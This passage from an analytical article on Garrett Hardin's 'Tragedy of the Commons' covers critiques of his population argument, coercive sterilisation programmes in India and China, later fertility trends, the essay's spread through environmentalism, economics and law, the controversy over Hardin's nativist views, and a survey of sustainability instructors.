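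Crowe also doubted that the state could force a settlement. The wars in Algeria and Vietnam suggested to Crowe that no government can sustain coercion against the active resistance of about 10 percent of its people unless it is prepared to commit genocide. Crowe argued that even a regulator created by public demand would tend to come to favor the industries it regulates. Once the agency exists, the public loses interest, while the industries keep up the pressure and eventually supply its staff.

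Hardin had anticipated part of this. Laws can't spell out every condition under which it is safe to burn rubbish in a back yard, so legislators leave the details to officials, whom he called "singularly liable to corruption". He quoted the Latin question about who will watch the watchers, and said the great challenge was to invent "corrective feedbacks" to keep officials honest. But he didn't suggest any, and Crowe's account of how the public loses interest helps explain why they are hard to invent. Hardin took Crowe's criticism seriously enough to reprint it in a 1977 anthology he edited with John Baden.

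Crowe was too pessimistic about pollution. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and American air became much cleaner over the following decades, despite industry pressure and much disagreement about values. Crowe's objections are stronger when applied to births, because family size is closely tied to religion and personal identity.

### Coercion in India and China

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, was among the leaders who signed the population statement. She governed under a state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, and Birke puts the number of forced sterilisations in those years at 8.1 million. Some government employees faced losing their jobs if they refused. Gandhi defended the programme by saying that "some personal rights have to be kept in abeyance" for the sake of "the human rights of the nation". Voters removed her from office in 1977, partly because of the sterilisations.

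China restricted most urban couples to one child from about 1980 until the end of 2015, and many rural couples to one or two. Officials enforced the limits with fines and, in many places, with forced abortions and sterilisations. The policy's effect on the birth rate is hard to isolate because fertility had already fallen from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to under three by the end of that decade. Some of this fall came from an earlier campaign for later marriage and fewer children, which also involved pressure. Births kept falling after the government allowed two children and then three. The UN now expects China's population to drop from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024).

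In Hardin's defence, neither programme met his condition. Chinese citizens could not vote on their country's programme, and Indian voters rejected theirs at the first opportunity. He had distinguished mutual coercion from the arbitrary decisions of "distant and irresponsible bureaucrats". Still, the two cases suggest that governments find it easiest to control births when they don't need consent, and Hardin offered no safeguard against that beyond the condition itself. Population experts were not all repelled by the programmes. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first population award jointly to Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's programme.

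### Births since 1968

The world has more than twice as many people as when Hardin wrote, but growth has slowed greatly. Geruso and Spears give average fertility as about 5 births per woman in 1950 and a little above 2 today, and two-thirds of people now live in countries where it is below two. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the current edition, puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from an estimate of about 30 percent a decade earlier. Its central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

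That may be too high. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They think the world fell below replacement fertility in 2026 and that its population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056. In recent data from 37 countries, they found 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected. The steepest declines are among poorer and less educated women.

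Coercion can't account for most of the fall in fertility, since fertility also fell in countries that never restricted births. Hardin's claim that people must give up the freedom to breed if growth is to stop therefore looks wrong. His thesis that the population problem has no technical solution holds up better. Contraceptives made it easier to have smaller families, but couples also had to want smaller families, which was a change in values. Hardin wrongly thought that only coercion could bring about such a change in time.

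His remark about prosperous populations is also out of date. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* reports that population had peaked by 2024 in 63 countries and areas, including Germany and Japan. Hardin expected a people that had found its best size to stay there, but the UN projects that the population of this group will shrink by 14 percent over thirty years. Davis's warning about private decisions on family size also applies to these countries, though some of their governments now want more births.

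These governments are also testing the milder kind of coercion, but with payments instead of charges. Aris reports that Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. Geruso and Spears find that such policies can greatly change the number of births in a given year without much changing how many children women have over their lifetimes. Charges for extra children might have worked better than payments, particularly among poor families, but the evidence gives little reason to think that a charge like a parking meter would have stopped population growth in 1968.

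## How the essay spread through environmentalism, economics and teaching

Most people who took up the essay after 1968 cared less about population growth than Hardin did. They wanted a short explanation of why people ruin what they share, and they found one in his example of the pasture.

### Citations, reprints and requests

The essay reached general readers and students before it drew much attention from scholars. *Science* printed hundreds of reprints, which sold out within weeks, according to Distillations' *A Tragedy with No End* (2024), and the *Washington Post* published a shortened version in May 1969. Locher found only eighteen academic articles citing the essay in 1969, but anthology editors were quick to reprint it. The Garrett Hardin Society's *Garrett Hardin Bioliography* (2001) numbers the essay's reprintings up to 111, more than forty of which had appeared by the end of 1973.

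The list of reprints is strangely varied. The Episcopal Diocese of California reprinted the essay in 1969, and the US Chamber of Commerce used it in 1970 in a course for economic discussion groups. It later appeared in the *Norton Reader*, a standard anthology for writing students, as well as a property law textbook, a collection called *Eugenics Then and Now* and a science fiction reader. The total is somewhat inflated, because the list counts new editions of the same book separately and includes extracts as short as 600 words.

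Citation totals for Hardin's essay vary widely by database. Locher's search of Web of Science in August 2012 returned 4,320 citations, all in English-language articles. In his 2019 Scientific American article *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons*, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger put the figure at almost 40,000 without naming a database. The search engine Scinapse listed about 14,700 in December 2025. These numbers don't form a trend, since each database covers different publications.

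Some of the growth also reflects the expansion of academic publishing. Van Laerhoven and Ostrom (2007) report in *Traditions and Trends in the Study of the Commons* that titles containing "the commons" or "common property" were very rare before 1968. They identified more than 10,000 journal articles on the subject from 1985 to 2005, but the increase did not look exceptional when they compared it with the increase in articles on randomly chosen search words.

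The essay's reputation as one of the most cited papers in *Science* is harder to confirm, because none of these totals ranks it against the journal's other papers. Janssen, Smith-Heisters and colleagues (2019), in *‘Tragedy of the commons’ as conventional wisdom in sustainability education*, note that it is one of the articles readers most often request from *Science* and one of the texts American universities most often assign, though neither fact shows how often it is cited. Within narrower fields, it is among the most cited articles in ecological economics and came 31st in a citation count for research on climate change.

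Citation counts also miss much of the essay's influence. *Twentieth-Century Classic Books and Benchmark Publications in Biology* (Barrett, Mabry and Smocovitis, 2002) surveyed American biologists. According to *The 20th anniversary of Elinor Ostrom’s Governing the Commons* (van Laerhoven and Berge, 2011), the biologists considered Hardin's essay the article with the greatest impact on their career training. Yet in 1990 natural scientists had cited it fewer than ten times, while social scientists had cited it more than fifty times. Most likely, biologists read it as students, remembered it, and had little reason to cite it in their own research. They may have remembered it without agreeing with it.

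### Earth Day, the Club of Rome and the Newfoundland cod

Two paperbacks connected with the first Earth Day, in April 1970, brought the argument to the new environmental movement. *The Environmental Handbook* reprinted the essay, and *Earth Day: The Beginning* included an improvised summary of it.

Many environmentalists accepted Hardin's diagnosis of the population problem but not his remedy. Paul Ehrlich's group Zero Population Growth, founded in 1968, had almost 33,000 members within two years. It campaigned for voluntary birth control and sterilisation, although Hardin had argued that voluntary restraint would be self-defeating.

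The Club of Rome, an international group worried about the limits of economic growth, applied the argument to the whole planet. Its report *The Limits to Growth* came out in 1972, and writers in its circle began to describe the oceans and the atmosphere as commons that countries would have to manage together. The group's co-founder Aurelio Peccei wrote in 1977 that the entire planet was "a typical example" of Hardin's tragedy. Locher notes that these writers, like Hardin, linked the problem to population. The earliest mention Locher found in France is a 1974 magazine column by the philosopher André Gorz, who used the argument to explain overfishing. Gorz wanted new campaigns to lower birth rates in poor countries, as long as the West also supported their development and political emancipation.

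Hardin's remedy is hard to apply to the atmosphere because no government can bind all the others. Countries have sometimes bound themselves by treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering.

Governments used the phrase too. In a long policy report in May 1976, Canada's Fisheries and Marine Service blamed the fishing industry's troubles on an "open-access, free-for-all fishery", mentioned the tragedy of the commons, and called for a public body to control access. This was a fairly accurate description of the cod grounds off Newfoundland, where factory ships had moved in and the yearly catch had risen from 360,000 tons in 1959 to 810,000 in 1968. But the Service complained particularly about overcapacity among the small inshore boats, even though roughly 80 percent of the cod was caught offshore.

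Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977, but the cod stock still collapsed. Distillations describes how the government shut out foreign ships but rescued the Canadian seafood companies, which boomed in the 1980s as the stock fell. In 1992 the government had to stop cod fishing, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Ending open access had not been enough, because the government still allowed too much fishing.

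### Gordon's fishery and the question of priority

Economists had less to learn from the essay because H. Scott Gordon's 1954 article on fisheries had already explained, more carefully, why open access wastes a resource.

Suppose that running a boat for a season costs 20, including a normal living for its owner, and that when n boats fish the same waters, each lands a catch worth 100 − n. The fleet's total profit is n(80 − n). This is greatest with 40 boats, which make 40 each and 1,600 together, so a sole owner of the fishery would stop at 40. If anyone can fish there, more boats will keep arriving as long as fishing is profitable, until there are 80 boats, each landing a catch worth 20 and making no profit.

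Hardin argued that herdsmen would ruin a shared pasture. Gordon argued that fishermen would destroy the profit from a shared fishery, but he doubted that they would exhaust the stocks. He thought pastures and game animals were more vulnerable. The two arguments are otherwise very close. Gordon also used the pasture as an example, treated common property as if it were open access, and offered the same choice between exclusive ownership and control by an outside authority.

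This resemblance has led people to ask whether Hardin borrowed the idea. Locher went through Hardin's papers and concluded that he had not. Hardin's reading lists from before 1968 contain no economics, and he did not cite Gordon until the early 1970s. In a 1979 letter to the biologist Edward O. Wilson, Hardin wrote that several economists had told him about Gordon's article after his own came out, and that he then read it and thought it less profound than his. The letter is Hardin's own account, written eleven years after the essay, but the reading lists support it.

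Hardin could have known that others were working on the problem, but he wrote about the oceans as if no one had discussed it. Scheiber, in *The "Commons" Discourse on Marine Fisheries Resources*, shows that scientists, lawyers and policymakers had discussed the "dilemma of the commons" at sea for much of the twentieth century. By 1966 coastal nations had established control over fishing within twelve miles of their shores.

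Few economists cited Hardin in the first decade, and Frischmann and colleagues find that those who did mostly credited him with a good name for something they already knew. In 1975, for example, J. H. Dales described how weak property rights lead to overuse and then used what he called "Hardin's apt phrase". Lawyers encountered the essay that year in Bruce Ackerman's *Economic Foundations of Property Law*, a reader that one historian considers the turning point in the essay's reception among lawyers.

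### The free-market version

By the end of the 1970s, economists were citing Hardin alongside Ronald Coase and Harold Demsetz, whose work on property rights had very different origins. On the property-rights view, the way to stop overuse is to give the resource an owner who can sell it, and who therefore has a reason to look after it and charge other users.

A group of economists including John Baden and Terry Anderson turned this into an environmental programme called new resource economics. Two research organisations in Montana supported it, and Locher finds Hardin's essay cited throughout the programme's literature. The group wanted private owners for land, water and even wildlife. They knew that Hardin had offered public control as an alternative, but argued that officials serve special interests and so make poor guardians. Crowe had raised a similar doubt about regulators in 1969, but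 did not conclude that private ownership was the answer.

Hardin was willing to work with free-market advocates. He edited an anthology with Baden in 1977 and wrote for the *Cato Journal*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, in 1982. But the free-market version of his argument left out that he had always supported public conservation and had complained in the essay itself about ranchers who pressed the government to let more animals onto federal land.

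Economists largely left population out of their account. In the 1970s, however, Hardin favoured a market in births for the United States, an idea he took from the economist Kenneth Boulding. People would hold permits to have children and could sell the permits to each other. This would have suited the property-rights argument fairly well, at least in form, because it would have capped total births and let people trade permits within the cap.

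### Why Hardin's version lasted

Gordon's article appeared fourteen years before Hardin's essay, proposed the same two remedies and had better economics, yet Hardin's is the one people outside economics know. The title must be part of the reason. Dales's remark is direct evidence that at least one economist cited Hardin for the phrase. *The Tragedy of the 'Tragedy of the Commons'* reaches the same conclusion about the wider literature, finding that authors typically use the phrase to suggest a coming catastrophe and then attach whatever solution they already favour. The comparison with Gordon doesn't isolate the title's effect, however, because Hardin published in *Science*, which has readers in every field, while Gordon published in the more specialised *Journal of Political Economy*.

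Locher puts more weight on the structure of the story. It has few parts, and a writer can replace the cattle with fishing boats or government spending without changing anything else. The range of reprintings fits this explanation, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that editors liked a short, vivid essay.

The essay succeeded at first because of its timing. Readers had just bought *The Population Bomb*, and in 1969 an oil spill fouled the coast near Hardin's university and a polluted river caught fire in Cleveland. But timing can't explain why interest kept growing long after the population scare had passed. By 1996, social scientists were citing the essay more than ninety times a year.

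There is better evidence that people with opposed politics could use Hardin's remedy. Canadian officials cited him in support of government control, and the Montana economists cited him in support of private ownership. Janssen and colleagues add that he was dramatic about the need to act but vague about how. The anthropologist Tobias Haller, quoted in Distillations, thinks the essay has lasted because it justifies moving resources from local users to states and markets. In the 1970s, Lesotho and Ghana did take over forests that communities had long managed, but the movement towards central control had begun in the 1960s, so Hardin can at most have strengthened it.

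Hardin's critics also helped spread the essay. Ostrom and her colleagues often began with his argument before explaining what was wrong with it, and Locher thinks this did much to keep it in circulation. The citation totals therefore include many citations by people who disagreed with him.

### Lifeboat ethics and the dispute over Hardin

In 1974 Hardin published two versions of an essay on "lifeboat ethics". He compared rich countries to crowded lifeboats that would sink if they took in everyone who wanted to board. He also extended the commons argument to food aid, saying that a world food bank would be "a commons in disguise" because poor countries could draw on it without limiting their own population growth. The editor of *Psychology Today* subtitled its version "The case against helping the poor" without consulting him, but the subtitle was not unfair. Hardin joined the Environmental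 Fund, which campaigned against sending food to poor countries.

Hardin then turned to immigration. John Tanton, a former president of Zero Population Growth, founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR) in 1978 to campaign for closing the borders, and Hardin held leadership positions in it from the mid-1980s until 1996. In 1995 FAIR published a collection of his writings, *The Immigration Dilemma: Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons*, so Hardin himself connected the 1968 essay to immigration. He had also sat on the board of the American Eugenics Society in the early 1970s. In 1994 he signed a statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that, as Janssen and colleagues describe it, attributed differences in average IQ between black and white Americans largely to genes.

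Mildenberger's 2019 article brought the case against Hardin to a wide audience. It calls Hardin a racist, eugenicist, nativist and Islamophobe, and argues that he used worries about scarcity to justify racial discrimination. Hardin's later career supports much of this, but Mildenberger reads parts of the 1968 essay carelessly. He says Hardin wrote at length about the benefits of letting the children of "improvident parents" starve, but Hardin mentioned their starvation in a single conditional sentence, as part of his point about the welfare state.

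The usual reply is that an argument should be judged separately from its author. Mildenberger partly accepts this, granting that Hardin's purposes "should not automatically condemn" the merits of the idea. The reply works well for the pasture example, because Gordon got much the same result from fishing boats and readers can check both calculations without knowing anything about either man. It works less well for the passages on births, where Hardin's politics help to explain why he found weak premises convincing.

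Scientific American's article also denies that climate change is a tragedy of the commons, and blames the fossil-fuel companies that blocked climate policy. But both explanations can be true, because emissions fit Hardin's account of pollution, and lobbying helps explain why voters and governments did not agree on limits.

In 2023 Hardin's former university in Santa Barbara called his eugenic and nativist views "morally repugnant" and said the essay had promoted an ideological agenda without engaging with scientific evidence.

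### In the classroom

Janssen and colleagues wanted to know whether the people who teach the essay also know the research that followed it. In March 2018 they wrote to 549 instructors of introductory sustainability courses at American universities, and 177 replied. They got another 98 responses by posting the survey to the mailing list of an environmental studies association, where only about 5 percent responded. Of the 275 respondents, 250 taught the tragedy of the commons.

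Seventy-four percent of these instructors agreed that the essay illustrates the fundamental dilemma that arises when people share resources, 42 percent that it demonstrates the need for external intervention, and 35 percent that it represents the foremost thinking on the commons. One in ten did not know of any alternative theory.

Instructors trained in the natural sciences had about 3.4 times the odds of agreeing more strongly that the essay shows a need for external intervention, compared with social scientists who finished their degrees at the same time. Their odds were about 4.5 times as high for the statement about foremost thinking. There was also some evidence that instructors with more recent degrees agreed less with both statements.

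Janssen and colleagues treat agreement with either statement as a misunderstanding. They disclose that they are former students and colleagues of Ostrom. The wording of the survey makes their conclusion less secure than it looks. An instructor might agree that the essay "demonstrates" a need for intervention because that is what Hardin argued. The statement about foremost thinking also included the claim that this is the one concept about commons governance that students should learn, and a teacher could believe that while knowing that the research has moved on. Several respondents complained about questions that combined two claims in this way.

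In written comments, two respondents said they had been Hardin's students in the 1970s and still admired the essay. Twelve said they taught it with Ostrom's work, and others used it as an example of a bad argument. One had learned in graduate school to scorn it, then finally read it and "thought it was pretty good". The survey did not ask whether instructors assign all six pages or an extract, or whether they tell their students it is about population.
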